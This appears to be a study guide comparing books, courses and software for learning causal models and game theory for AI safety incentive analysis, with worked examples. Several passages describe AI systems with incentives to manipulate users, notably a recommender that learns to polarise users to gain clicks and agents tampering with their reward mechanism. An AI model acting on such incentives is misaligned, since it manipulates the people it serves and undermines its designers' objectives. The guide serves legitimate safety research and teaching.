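# Textbooks, courses and software for learning causal models and game theory for AI safety research

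## What a researcher needs to be able to do

A causal model represents which parts of a system influence which others, so a researcher can use it to work out the effect of changing one part. Game theory studies decision-makers whose results depend on one another's choices. Since about 2019, a group of AI safety researchers, many of them at DeepMind and the University of Oxford, has combined the two into a method for predicting what AI systems will do. The researcher draws a diagram of the system's decision, the information it has when it decides, the objective its training rewards, and the parts of the world that connect them. They then use the diagram to work out what the system would gain by observing or influencing something.

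Researchers can use the method without looking inside the system. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, give the example of a chess program, which often has an incentive to capture its opponent's queen. Anyone who knows the rules can predict this without reading the program's code, provided the program is "smart enough" to do what helps it win. They call such predictions imperfect. A weak program, for example, may miss the queen. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) had earlier asked, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, what a system can have an incentive to observe and what it can have an incentive to control. Designers can use the answers to see where a system needs protection. For instance, they may want a reinforcement learning agent to leave its reward mechanism alone, or a classifier of job applications to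 ignore ethnicity.

In their introduction to a series of tutorials on causal graphs, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues argue that researchers need these graphs as well as statistics because influence, manipulation, intention and the response to an instruction are all causal notions. For example, a news feed that shows angry posts to angry people may have made them angry, or may only have detected that they already were. The correlation is the same in both cases, but only the first is manipulation.

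Researchers need game theory because AI systems increasingly act among other systems and people who adjust to them. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) starts from another concern, that several simple agents might inadvertently form a collective agent with capabilities and goals that none of its members has.

### A recommender as a graph

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that can illustrate most of the definitions. An algorithm chooses which posts to show a user. Its designers want it to get clicks by matching posts to the user's interests, not by showing them polarising content until they become more predictable.

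The smallest version has three variables: the posts shown (D), which are either political or apolitical; the user's opinion (O); and the user's clicks (U). Posts affect opinion, and both affect clicks, so the causal graph has the arrows D → O, D → U and O → U. A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles whose arrows run from direct causes to effects. The missing arrow from O to D means that, in this version, the algorithm picks posts without first observing the user's opinion.

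The graph becomes an influence diagram, which represents a decision problem, when D is drawn as a square (a decision node), U as a diamond (a utility node) and O as a circle (a chance node, which Everitt and colleagues call a "structure node"). The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its utility nodes, and no arrow may leave a utility node. An arrow into a decision node marks information that the agent has when it decides. Other arrows may represent only statistical dependence. The recommender graph is a causal influence diagram (CID), which is an influence diagram in which every arrow has a causal meaning.

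*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) draws a one-step Markov decision process, familiar from reinforcement learning, as a causal influence diagram (CID). The state is a chance node that feeds into the action, which is a decision node.

A CID does not specify how the decision gets its value. That is the job of a policy, a rule that gives an agent's choice, or probabilities over choices, for each thing it may observe. In the three-node graph the algorithm observes nothing, so a policy is just a fixed choice of posts or a coin toss between them. Once somebody fixes the policy, D becomes a variable like any other and the diagram turns into a structural causal model (SCM): a causal graph with a function for each variable that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. For the recommender the functions are

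$$D = \pi(E_D), \qquad O = f_O(D, E_O), \qquad U = f_U(D, O, E_U),$$

where π is the policy and the three noise terms are independent of one another. All the randomness sits in the noise terms. A programmer can think of an SCM as a simulation that takes its random draws as explicit inputs: with the same draws, it produces the same user and the same clicks.

### The recommender with numbers

Everitt and colleagues leave the functions abstract. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic short. One user in four is impressionable. A user who is impressionable and sees political posts becomes polarised, and everyone else stays moderate. Independently of this, users are in the mood to click on anything on one visit in five. They click when they are in that mood, or when they are polarised and looking at political posts. The policy decides whether to show political posts by flipping a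 fair coin.

Suppose first that an analyst finds the polarised users in the logs and counts how many clicked. Only political posts polarise anyone in this model, so every polarised user saw political posts, and all of them clicked. The probability of a click given a polarised opinion is therefore 1.

Suppose instead that something outside the model, perhaps a television programme, polarises the user. This is an intervention, written do(O=polarised). It sets a variable from outside, which cuts the arrows into that variable and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the picture, the arrow from D to O disappears, along with the influence of the noise term for O, but the arrows from D and O to U remain. In the equations, a constant replaces $f_O$. The coin still decides the posts, so half of these users see political posts and always click, while the other half see apolitical posts and click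 one time in five. The probability of a click is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The two answers differ because a polarised opinion is evidence about which posts the user saw when it is observed in the logs, but not when it is imposed from outside. Confusing the two cases is probably the most common beginner's mistake in the subject, and ordinary supervised learning gives little practice in avoiding it.

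The opposite intervention, do(O=moderate), gives a click probability of 0.2 whichever posts the user sees. Without any intervention, political posts get a click with probability 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4, and apolitical posts with probability 0.2. An algorithm trained to maximise clicks would therefore learn to show political posts, which get more clicks only because they change the user's opinion.

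Counterfactual questions, about what would have happened in the same case had some variable been different, are harder. For example, if a particular user saw political posts and clicked, would she have clicked had the posts been apolitical? *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard three-step procedure for answering such questions.

1. Abduction: update the noise terms on what happened. A click after political posts has probability 0.4, and users in the mood to click on anything account for 0.2 of that. The probability that this user was in the mood therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.5.
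2. Action: set the posts to apolitical.
3. Prediction: run the model forward. Apolitical posts polarise nobody, so she clicks only if she was in the mood. The answer is 0.5.

For a user the analyst knows nothing about, the same change of posts gives 0.2. The counterfactual changes the posts but keeps the first click as evidence about the user who made it. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues give a smaller example in *Causality*. A sprinkler runs exactly when it is not raining, and the grass turns green if it rains or the sprinkler runs. Seeing the sprinkler on and the grass green lowers the probability of rain from 30% to zero, so the grass would not have been green with the sprinkler off.

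These three kinds of question form Pearl's causal hierarchy, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and each level requires the modeller to know more. Counting clicks in logs requires only a joint distribution. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires a graph whose arrows are truly causal. Answering counterfactual questions generally requires the functions themselves, and *Causality* notes that these are often hard to determine in practice. In an AI system, some functions are easier to determine than others. The designers wrote the code that computes the reward, but nobody wrote down the function by which posts change a person's mind.

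Incentive analysis also nests one counterfactual inside another. In the example, the probability of a click falls from 0.4 to 0.2 if the user sees political posts but has the opinion she would have had after apolitical ones. Everitt and colleagues use this comparison in one of their definitions, under which the agent has a reason to use a variable O as a means if the utility changes when the decision acts through O alone.

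### Reading independence from the arrows

All of that needed numbers, which nobody has for most real systems. Much of the method therefore relies on d-separation, a rule for reading from a graph which variables are independent once others are known. It treats every path between two variables as a sequence of three-node pieces, of which there are only three types. *Causal Inference in AI Education* (Forney and Mueller, 2022) illustrates each type with an everyday story.

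A chain is X → Z → Y. For example, smoking (X) deposits tar in the lungs (Z), which leads to cancer (Y). Smoking predicts cancer, but in this simplified model, once a doctor knows how much tar a patient has, knowing whether they smoke doesn't improve the prediction. A fork is X ← Z → Y. For example, hot weather (Z) raises both ice cream sales (X) and crime (Y), so the two rise and fall together, but they are unrelated among days with the same temperature. In both patterns, knowing Z blocks the path between X and Y.

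A collider, X → Z ← Y, works the opposite way. It blocks a path until somebody learns the value of Z, or of something Z causes. For example, two roommates each flip a coin, and a bell rings if the coins match. The coins are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees one coin knows the other. Two variables are d-separated when every path between them contains at least one block.

The three-node recommender graph is too small to practise d-separation on, because an arrow joins every pair of variables and so no two can be d-separated. The fuller graph in *Agent Incentives* adds the user's original opinions and a model of those opinions, which the algorithm uses to choose posts. The original opinions point to the model and to the influenced opinions, and the model points to the posts. As in the smaller graph, the posts point to the influenced opinions and the clicks, and the influenced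 opinions point to the clicks.

When the posts are known, the model still carries information about clicks, because a path between them remains open. This path runs from the model back to the original opinions, then forward through the influenced opinions to the clicks. It has a fork at the original opinions and a chain at the influenced opinions, and neither variable is known. Knowing the original opinions as well blocks this path at the fork, and the posts already block every route that leaves the model in the other direction. The model then no longer helps predict clicks, because it served only as a stand-in for the original opinions.

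The same graph contains a collider that misleads people. If the algorithm chooses posts at random, the arrow from the model to the posts is removed, and posts are independent of users' original opinions. They become dependent if the data is restricted to users who end up polarised, because a polarised user who saw only mild posts was probably polarised from the start. Researchers who filter a dataset by its outcome unintentionally create this kind of dependence.

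A learner should notice early that a graph can rule out a dependence but cannot by itself establish one. As Hammond and colleagues state the rule, d-separated variables are independent in every distribution that fits the graph, whereas variables that are not d-separated are dependent in at least one such distribution. The same limit applies to incentive criteria, which test from the graph alone whether a given incentive can arise for some choice of numbers in the model. The literature has four of them for a single decision, covering value of information, response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives. Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledge in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that such an analysis is binary, so it does not distinguish a faint incentive from an overwhelming one.

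### When others respond

So far we have treated the user as part of the algorithm's environment. But a user who can close the app in response to what the algorithm does is a player, and a researcher needs game theory to predict the outcome.

Game theory's basic idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, illustrates it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each choose whether to stay quiet or "fink" on the other. Each gets 2 if both stay quiet and 1 if both fink. If only one finks, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Both finking is the only equilibrium, because in every other case a player who is staying quiet would do better to fink. Both players would prefer mutual silence, so an equilibrium can be worse for everyone than another outcome.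 A game can also have more than one equilibrium. In another of Osborne's games, two players get 1 each if both choose B, 2 each if both choose C, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing B and both choosing C are equilibria. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, and the only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails at random with equal odds.

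Timing adds a complication. Suppose the algorithm chooses its posts first, and the user sees them before deciding whether to stay or leave. The payoffs are again invented. If the user stays, political posts give the algorithm 3 and the user 1, while apolitical posts give each of them 2. If the user leaves, both get 0. If the user's policy is to leave after political posts and stay after apolitical ones, the algorithm's best reply is to show apolitical posts. Given that reply, the user can't gain by changing policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and a comforting one because the user gets their highest payoff.

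It depends on the user's threat to leave, but a user who actually faces political posts gets 1 by staying and 0 by leaving, so would stay. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham call this a non-credible threat in *Subgame Perfection*, the slides for a lecture in their game theory course. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out such threats. It is a Nash equilibrium that is also an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that can be played on its own. According to the teaching notes *Subgame perfection*, a position starts a subgame only if no player moving there or later could confuse their position with one outside the subgame. A researcher can find the equilibrium in a game like this one by starting with the last mover and working backwards. The user stays whatever the posts, so the algorithm shows political ones, and a safety case that relied on the user's threat would have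 been wrong.

The game can also be drawn as a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), which is an influence diagram whose decisions and utilities belong to several agents. This one has two squares for the decisions and two diamonds for the utilities. An arrow runs from the algorithm's decision to the user's because the user sees the posts. Each decision also has an arrow to each utility.

Adding players can overturn conclusions that hold for a single agent. For example, more information never hurts a lone agent that decides well, but *Incentives from a causal perspective* explains that it can hurt an agent facing an adversary, because an adversary who knows what the agent knows may behave more cautiously.

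### The fluency test

This reference compares books, courses and software by how soon they lead to working fluency. For this purpose, a researcher is fluent if they can do the six tasks below without help. This definition is the reference's own. No university or professional body uses it, and someone with another purpose, such as estimating the effects of drugs, would choose different tasks.

1. Read independences off a graph. Given eight or ten nodes, decide whether two of them are independent once certain others are known, and point to the open path if they are not.
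2. Compute an intervention and a counterfactual from an SCM with numbers, as for the recommender, and explain why they differ from each other and from a conditional probability.
3. Turn a described training setup into a CID. The input is a paragraph of prose about what a system sees, what it does and what earns reward, and the output is a graph that the researcher can defend arrow by arrow.
4. Apply the four incentive criteria to that graph by hand.
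5. Solve a small game for its Nash and subgame perfect equilibria, and draw it as a MAID.
6. Check the results in code. The usual tool is PyCID, an open-source Python library for these diagrams, which turns up outside the group that wrote it: *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), for example, cites it in work on language-model agents.

The tasks are not equally hard, and drawing the causal graph deserves extra attention because every later step takes the graph as given. For example, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes incentive analysis as working out, from a given causal graph, what the agent has an incentive to do.

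The recommender example shows what can go wrong. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user, instead of for actual clicks. In the new graph, no path leads from the posts through the user's influenced opinions to the reward, so the incentive to shape those opinions disappears. *Discovering Agents* (2022) questions this graph. Builders commonly fit such user models to past users' clicks. If they did so here, a change in how people react to recommended content would also change the predictions, so the redesigned system may keep the incentive. Everitt and colleagues had required the model to predict what the original user would click, and they suggested training it on posts offered one at a time. The two papers are therefore close, and their remaining difference is about where the training data came from, which no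 graphical criterion can determine.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) is a good, careful example of the same skill. It starts from the Markov decision process of a media recommender, extracts what it calls a naive CID, and then adds a variable for the user's hidden opinions. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a Q-learning algorithm (a standard reinforcement learning method) in the study's simulation learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more consistently. This is evidence that a learner can find such an incentive, though the experimenters had designed the simulated users' opinions to be changeable.

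### What the reader already has

This section assumes a machine learning researcher who knows probability, Python and basic reinforcement learning but hasn't studied causal inference or game theory. This researcher already knows more of the material than the unfamiliar terms suggest. Expected utility is expected reward, and a policy is the same object as in reinforcement learning. Solving a causal influence diagram (CID) with one decision and known numbers means choosing the action with the highest expected reward for each observation. Backward induction will look familiar to anyone who has computed values from the last time step to the first.

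A researcher may not already know Bayesian networks, which are graphs like those above without the causal interpretation. Forney and Mueller wrote in 2022 that general AI courses already teach d-separation along with Bayesian networks, but that most AI curricula leave out causal topics. A researcher who came in through deep learning may have learned neither Bayesian networks nor d-separation. Those who did take a general AI course will be reviewing how to read independences from a graph, and colliders are usually the part they have forgotten.

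Interventions are partly familiar to reinforcement learning researchers. An agent's action is an intervention, so they have a good intuition for do(D=d), but much less for do(O=o), where the analyst sets a variable that no action of the agent sets directly. Counterfactuals about a single past case are new to most people, as are the incentive criteria. Equilibrium is also new, and a background in reinforcement learning can make it harder to learn, because these researchers habitually treat the environment as fixed and look for the best response to it. In a game, they also have to solve for the other players' policies.

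The literature requires different levels of background. *Causality* requires only basic familiarity with conditional probability, and it progresses from the sprinkler example to games with several agents in the length of a blog post. Hammond and colleagues assume basic familiarity with both probabilistic graphical models and game theory, which they review in a few dense pages of definitions. Reading *Causality* is not enough preparation for their paper.

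## Pearl's books and other texts and courses on causality

The Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members wrote many of the papers on agent incentives, recommends three books to newcomers, all by Judea Pearl. It suggests *The Book of Why* as an accessible introduction, then *Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer* for its formal frameworks and exercises, and then *Causality*, which it describes as the deepest account but "not an easy read". In that last book it singles out chapters 1, 3 and 7. (Hammond, Everitt and colleagues gave their blog post the same title, so the book appears below as Pearl's *Causality*.)

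The advice comes from people who use the method every day, but it is only three sentences of background reading on a web page. It lists the books from easiest to hardest, which may not be the fastest order for someone who already knows probability and Python. The newest paper on the page is from 2024, so the group may not have considered more recent books for machine learning readers.

### Pearl's three books

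Pearl wrote *The Book of Why* (2018) with Dana Mackenzie for the general public. In a little over 400 pages, they explain the causal hierarchy, which they call the "ladder of causation", through stories such as the long dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Pearl also criticises AI research in the book. According to Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he thinks the field got stuck on probabilistic associations, and he dismissed the achievements of deep learning as "just curve fitting". He said this before today's language models existed, and readers can learn the method without deciding whether he was right.

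The book has no exercises. A reader can explain why finding a polarised user in the logs differs from polarising one, but probably couldn't compute either probability. The book is therefore slow preparation for the fluency test, but it suits readers who want the motivation first or find the notation off-putting.

*Causal Inference in Statistics: A Primer* (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016) teaches readers to calculate. It covers the core of the subject for students of elementary statistics in 126 pages, including study questions. Chapter 1 (34 pages) reviews probability and introduces graphs and SCMs. Chapter 2 (18 pages) covers d-separation, chapter 3 (36 pages) predicting the effects of interventions, and chapter 4 (38 pages) counterfactuals. Pearl and his co-authors call chapter 4 "somewhat advanced", mainly because its notation is new to most students.

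A machine learning researcher can skip much of this, including the half of chapter 1 that covers probability and regression. The sections that help with the fluency test are 1.4 and 1.5 on graphs and SCMs, 2.1 to 2.4 on d-separation, 3.1 to 3.3 on interventions and adjustment, 3.5 on actions that depend on an observation, 3.7 on mediation, chapter 4 up to section 4.3.2, and the short passages on mediation in 4.4.5 and 4.5.2. Together they are about 65 pages.

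Mediation analysis splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not. The nested counterfactual in the recommender example was a split of this kind. Mediation is on this short list because readers who have practised on the *Primer*'s hiring examples will find the incentive definition that uses such a counterfactual much easier.

People studying alone may not be able to get solutions to the *Primer*'s study questions. Ang Li and Andrew Forney wrote solutions, but the preface describes them as available to instructors from the publisher. A reader who knows Python can check most numerical answers by simulating the model, which is also good practice. For owners of an early printing, the list of corrections that Pearl and colleagues last revised in July 2020 is also useful.

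University teachers still use the book. The University of Edinburgh's 2026 course teaches counterfactuals from chapter 4, and Penn State's *Principles of Causal Inference* assigns chapter 3 with two chapters of Brady Neal's free notes, described below. In the lecture *Counterfactuals* at the University of California, Irvine, Dechter (2023) paired chapter 4 with chapter 9 of Pearl's *Causality*.

Pearl published *Causality* in 2000 and a second edition in 2009. It has more than 450 pages and no exercises, and proceeds largely by definition, theorem and proof. The working group's three chapters make up about 140 of those pages.

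Chapter 1 covers the same material as the first half of the *Primer* (probability, Bayesian networks, d-separation and causal models), but faster and more rigorously. Chapter 3 is about when you can work out the effect of an intervention from data. It includes the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do(X=x) as one that does not. Chapter 7 contains the formal theory of counterfactuals, including the definition of an SCM that Forney and Mueller quote and the axioms that counterfactuals obey. Under one of these axioms, composition, if setting X to x would give W the value w, then also forcing W to w changes nothing else.

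Chapter 7 is the most valuable of the three for incentive analysis. The incentive definitions use its notation, in which $Y_x(u)$ means the value Y would have in case u if somebody set X to x. Chapter 3 mostly deals with a problem that rarely arises in incentive analysis.

A course at Columbia University (2022) that uses Pearl's *Causality* expected students to know discrete mathematics, calculus, statistics, some programming and machine learning, including graphical models. Most machine learning researchers know all of these except perhaps graphical models, so they can follow the book, though it is a slow place to start.

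### Adjustment, with numbers

Chapter 3 of the *Primer* begins with the adjustment formula, which calculates the effect of an intervention from observational data. A safety researcher needs it when, for example, a company shares its logs but won't allow experiments on its users.

Suppose the logs come from an old recommender. Let Z = 1 for users who already follow politics, X = 1 for users who saw a political post, and Y = 1 for users who clicked. Half of all users follow politics. The old system showed a political post to 80% of them and to 20% of everyone else. These are the click rates, again with invented numbers:

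| | Political post (X=1) | Other post (X=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Follows politics (Z=1) | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Does not (Z=0) | 0.3 | 0.2 |

An analyst who ignores Z compares everyone who saw a political post with everyone who did not. Among users who saw one, 80% follow politics, so their click rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Among the others, only 20% do, so their click rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28. Political posts therefore seem to raise the probability of a click by 0.34.

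Yet each row of the table shows a gain of only 0.10. The graph explains the discrepancy. It has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y, so an interest in politics is a common cause of the post and the click. The joint distribution is a product of one factor per variable:

$$P(z, x, y) = P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid x, z).$$

An intervention on X cuts the arrow from Z to X, which deletes the factor P(x | z) and leaves the other two alone. Summing over Z gives the adjustment formula:

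$$P(Y=1 \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_z P(Y=1 \mid X=x, Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

If the company showed everyone a political post, the click rate would be 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50. If it showed no one a political post, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, so the causal difference is 0.10.

Both calculations average the same four click rates with different weights. The other 0.24 of the observed difference comes from who saw which post. People who follow politics have a click rate 0.4 higher on everything, and their share is 60 percentage points higher among those who saw political posts (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24).

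The error can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. If we swap the two columns of the table, a political post lowers the click rate by 0.10 in both groups. The naive comparison then gives 0.52 for political posts and 0.38 for other posts, an apparent gain of 0.14. This is Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population reverses in every subgroup. Pearl and colleagues open the first chapter of the *Primer* with it, and that chapter is free online.

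An analyst can use the back-door criterion to choose which variables to adjust for. A set of variables qualifies if none of them is an effect of X, direct or indirect, and together they block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Here the only such path is X ← Z → Y, and Z blocks it. Checking the criterion requires d-separation, so the *Primer*'s questions on it also give practice for the first fluency task.

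People who adjust for everything they have measured can break the rule against adjusting for effects of X. In the recommender from the previous section, political posts raised the click rate from 0.2 to 0.4 by polarising impressionable users. An analyst who compared only users with moderate opinions would find a rate of 0.2 after either kind of post and conclude that political posts make no difference. Adjusting for opinion removes the effect that a safety researcher is looking for. The *Primer* has a medical version of this problem, in which researchers record patients' blood pressure only after they have taken the drug. It also has a graph where the analyst must condition on a collider, and so must condition on another variable to block the path that this opens.

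### What Joe would have scored

Pearl and colleagues introduce counterfactuals about individuals with a student called Joe. A school assigns students by lottery to different amounts of time in an after-school programme (X). The programme affects how much homework they do (H), and both affect the exam score (Y). All three are in standard deviations above the average, and the model is

$$X = U_X, \qquad H = 0.5X + U_H, \qquad Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y,$$

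with independent noise terms. Joe has X = 0.5, H = 1 and Y = 1.5. What would he have scored if he had done twice as much homework?

1. Infer the noise. The equations give $U_X$ = 0.5, $U_H$ = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and $U_Y$ = 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75.
2. Intervene. Replace the equation for H with H = 2 and leave the other two as they are.
3. Recompute. Joe's score is now 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

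The three levels of the causal hierarchy give different answers in the same model. If a teacher made a randomly chosen student do H = 2, the expected score would be 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, because such a student has average programme time and average noise. If the teacher instead looked up students who did H = 2, their average score would be 1.5, assuming normally distributed noise. On average, those students have spent one standard deviation more time in the programme than the average student, which adds 0.7. Joe's answer of 1.9 is higher than both because it takes into account everything the teacher has learned about Joe. Anyone who can derive all three numbers and explain why they differ has more or less passed the second fluency task.

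(A reader who codes the model will notice that Joe is a strange student. For exam scores to have a variance of 1, $U_Y$ can have a variance of only 0.07, which puts Joe nearly three standard deviations from the mean on that term. The counterfactual arithmetic doesn't depend on this.)

In Joe's case, three measurements determine three noise terms exactly. Usually the evidence is consistent with several values of the noise terms, so the first step gives probabilities instead of exact values. The *Primer* illustrates this with a small model of a population containing three types of people, U = 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The equations are X = U and Y = X + U. Suppose we know only that a person's Y is above 2. How likely is it that setting X to 3 would raise Y?

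A person of type 1 has Y = 2, so the evidence rules that type out. Types 2 and 3 remain, now with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Setting X to 3 raises Y from 4 to 5 for a person of type 2. A person of type 3 already has X = 3, so Y stays the same. The answer is 2/3.

Models with a handful of types are worth practising on because they resemble the models an incentive analyst builds to test a claim about a graph. They take about ten lines of Python, and computing any counterfactual only requires finding the right rows and adding their probabilities.

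### Alternatives for machine learning readers

Forney and Mueller complain that even introductory causality textbooks have no direct examples from AI, and the *Primer*'s examples do come mostly from medicine, education and hiring. Several other texts are closer to what machine learning researchers read at work.

The best free substitute is Brady Neal's course, *Introduction to Causal Inference from a Machine Learning Perspective* (2020). It requires only basic probability, and Neal explains statistical terms as they come up and includes short exercises throughout the text. His account of how association flows along the paths of a graph is very good preparation for d-separation, and his chapters on interventions cover the same material as the *Primer*'s. But he spends much more time than the *Primer* on estimating effects from data and leaves counterfactuals until the end, so a reader who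 starts with Neal should still work through chapter 4 of the *Primer*.

*Elements of Causal Inference*, by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, is for people who want to learn causal models from data. It is concise, open-access and more mathematical than the *Primer*. A good part of it is about what assumptions would let an algorithm work out, from measurements of just two variables, which one affects the other. For example, the algorithm might be given the altitude and temperature of a set of towns and have to work out that altitude affects temperature. The designer of a training setup seldom faces this problem, but the chapters that define SCMs, interventions and counterfactuals are useful as a second explanation.

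*Causal AI* (Ness, 2025) teaches through Python code, using the deep learning library PyTorch, the probabilistic programming library Pyro and the causal inference library DoWhy. In a welcome note on Manning's site, Ness says he came to the subject through simulation and found hard ideas easier once he could simulate them. The book requires experience with data-science scripts and basic probability, which the intended reader has. Later topics include SCMs, interventions and counterfactuals, and Perlego also lists a chapter on causal decisions and reinforcement learning.

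The main drawback of Ness's book is its length. It has 520 pages, and anyone who runs and changes the code will take far longer than the 17 hours O'Reilly lists. Much of the book is about building causal inference into larger machine learning systems. For the fluency test, the chapters on SCMs and counterfactuals make a good companion to the *Primer*, particularly for readers who want to check their answers in code.

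Elias Bareinboim, who took his doctorate under Pearl at the University of California, Los Angeles, and now teaches at Columbia University, is writing a textbook called *Causal Artificial Intelligence*. In the abstract of his 2 September 2026 talk, *Towards Causal AI* (Bareinboim, 2026), he described the book as forthcoming and pointed readers to an online draft. Learners can use the draft now, but its contents and page numbers will probably change.

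*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) is available separately, but in places it calls itself a chapter and part of "the book", so it presumably belongs with the textbook. According to Bareinboim's publication list, his laboratory first issued it as a technical report in December 2024. The June 2026 version starts with SCMs and then recasts reinforcement learning in terms of them. The environment is an SCM that the agent cannot fully see, and the agent has a causal graph of it.

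Reinforcement learning researchers will find the causal hierarchy easier as Bareinboim and colleagues present it, using the example of a car. Predicting whether braking hard will avoid an accident requires knowledge about interventions, while asking whether braking hard prevented an accident is a counterfactual question. They then cover learning from logs with hidden common causes, combining logs with live experiments, and imitating an expert. The section closest to incentive analysis covers which variables an agent should act on and which it should observe first.

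Bareinboim and colleagues want to build agents that learn better policies, whereas an incentive analyst assumes that training will find a good policy and asks what the agent will then have an incentive to observe and influence. The main tool for that question is the influence diagram, which Bareinboim and colleagues mention only briefly in their introduction, as a method for planning in a known environment. The text is therefore a good second or third read for someone who already thinks in terms of Markov decision processes, but a long detour for someone who wants to analyse incentives soon.

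### What incentive analysis can do without

Much of the standard curriculum is for scientists who have data but do not know what caused it. Columbia University lists the theoretical topics of its current course as the causal hierarchy, causal Bayesian networks, learning graph structure, identification and the do-calculus, identification in linear models, bounding, and counterfactuals. Someone analysing incentives mainly needs the causal hierarchy, causal Bayesian networks and counterfactuals.

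Estimation is the first topic a reader can skip, because an incentive criterion uses no data. Estimation turns a finite sample into a number with a margin of error, and whole books are about doing it well. Pearl and colleagues say in the preface to the *Primer* that they don't cover it in any detail. That is an advantage for this purpose, though a statistician might see it as a gap.

Most identification theory can wait too. Identification means establishing whether an effect could be worked out from the available data if the sample were unlimited. This becomes hard when a common cause is unmeasured. For example, some unmeasured factor might make people more likely both to smoke and to get lung cancer, and the analyst cannot adjust for it. The front-door criterion still allows the effect to be calculated if smoking affects cancer only through tar deposits and the unmeasured factor does not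 affect tar directly. The analyst works out the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, then combines them.

An incentive analyst usually doesn't have to recover a particular effect from data, because the question is whether any model that fits the graph would give the agent the incentive. If the training environment is a simulator, the analyst can also intervene on it directly.

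Causal discovery, which means learning the graph from data, is also less useful than it sounds. Forney and Mueller explain why data alone often can't determine the graph. A chain X → Z → Y and a fork X ← Z → Y imply the same independences, so observational data can't distinguish them without further assumptions. The designer of an AI system often already knows which way the arrows point. For instance, the reward code takes the state as input, and the state at one time step can't depend on the state at the next. *Discovering Agents* is a partial exception, since Kenton and colleagues use experiments on a system to find out whether it contains an agent.

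### What the general texts leave out

None of Pearl's three books teaches the reader to model an agent with decision and utility nodes. In an ordinary SCM, an action comes from outside the model. The SCM can predict what happens when a doctor prescribes a drug or a school sets homework, but it leaves out their reasons for doing so, which a CID includes in the graph.

This changes what happens after an intervention. Suppose something outside the recommender keeps every user's opinion moderate. Under Pearl's usual rule, everything else in the model stays the same, so the algorithm still chooses between political and apolitical posts by coin flip. But suppose the algorithm had instead learned to show political posts, and its designers retrain it under the new conditions. Both kinds of post now get a click with probability 0.2, so retraining no longer favors political ones. A reader who has learned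 only Pearl's rule would miss this, because the rule treats the policy as a fixed mechanism.

The *Primer* comes closest to describing a policy in section 3.5, where the value of X depends on an observed variable, as when a doctor gives a drug only to patients with certain symptoms. But the analyst chooses this rule. The book does not include the concept of an agent that would pick one rule over another, so it does not cover incentives either.

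The general texts don't cover settings with more than one agent either. Bareinboim's laboratory is researching this, and issued reports on a causal approach to game theory in January 2025, on sequential causal games in March 2026 and on learning in causal Markov games in May 2026. These reports are for people who already know both causality and game theory, so a beginner still has to learn game theory from other books.

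### Reasons to learn more of the theory anyway

Reading 65 pages is enough for the hand calculations, but learners who stop there are left weak at drawing graphs. Omitting a common cause from a graph can reverse the answer that an incentive criterion gives.

The best reason to do more of the *Primer*'s chapter 3 than incentive analysis strictly requires is probably that people who work through many adjustment problems learn to look for common causes almost by reflex. In the fuller recommender graph from the previous section, for example, users' original opinions are a common cause of the algorithm's model of those opinions and the opinions users later hold. The model is the algorithm's only source of information about the user. If the analyst forgets to include the original opinions, the model connects to the rest of the graph only through the posts. It is then d-separated from clicks once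 the posts are known, and the analyst wrongly concludes that the algorithm gains nothing by consulting it.

Another reason is that the graphical criteria give only yes-or-no answers, such as whether the graph permits an incentive. If a recommender is already in use, a regulator will want to know how strongly it pushes users' opinions. Measuring that effect from logs requires at least adjustment, and often proper estimation.

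The research literature also reaches well beyond the four incentive criteria, and someone who knows only how to apply them could not use the following work with confidence. The Causal Incentives Working Group lists a paper on path-specific objectives, which are meant to let a system increase engagement by means other than manipulating the user. Readers need mediation analysis to follow it. Another paper, on counterfactual harm, argues that agents need a causal understanding of the world to minimise harm reliably when conditions change. Richens and Everitt (2024) show that an agent needs a causal model to generalise robustly under such changes. Langlois and Everitt found that Q-learning and SARSA, two textbook reinforcement learning algorithms, make different causal assumptions about their environment, so they learn different policies when a user overrides their actions.

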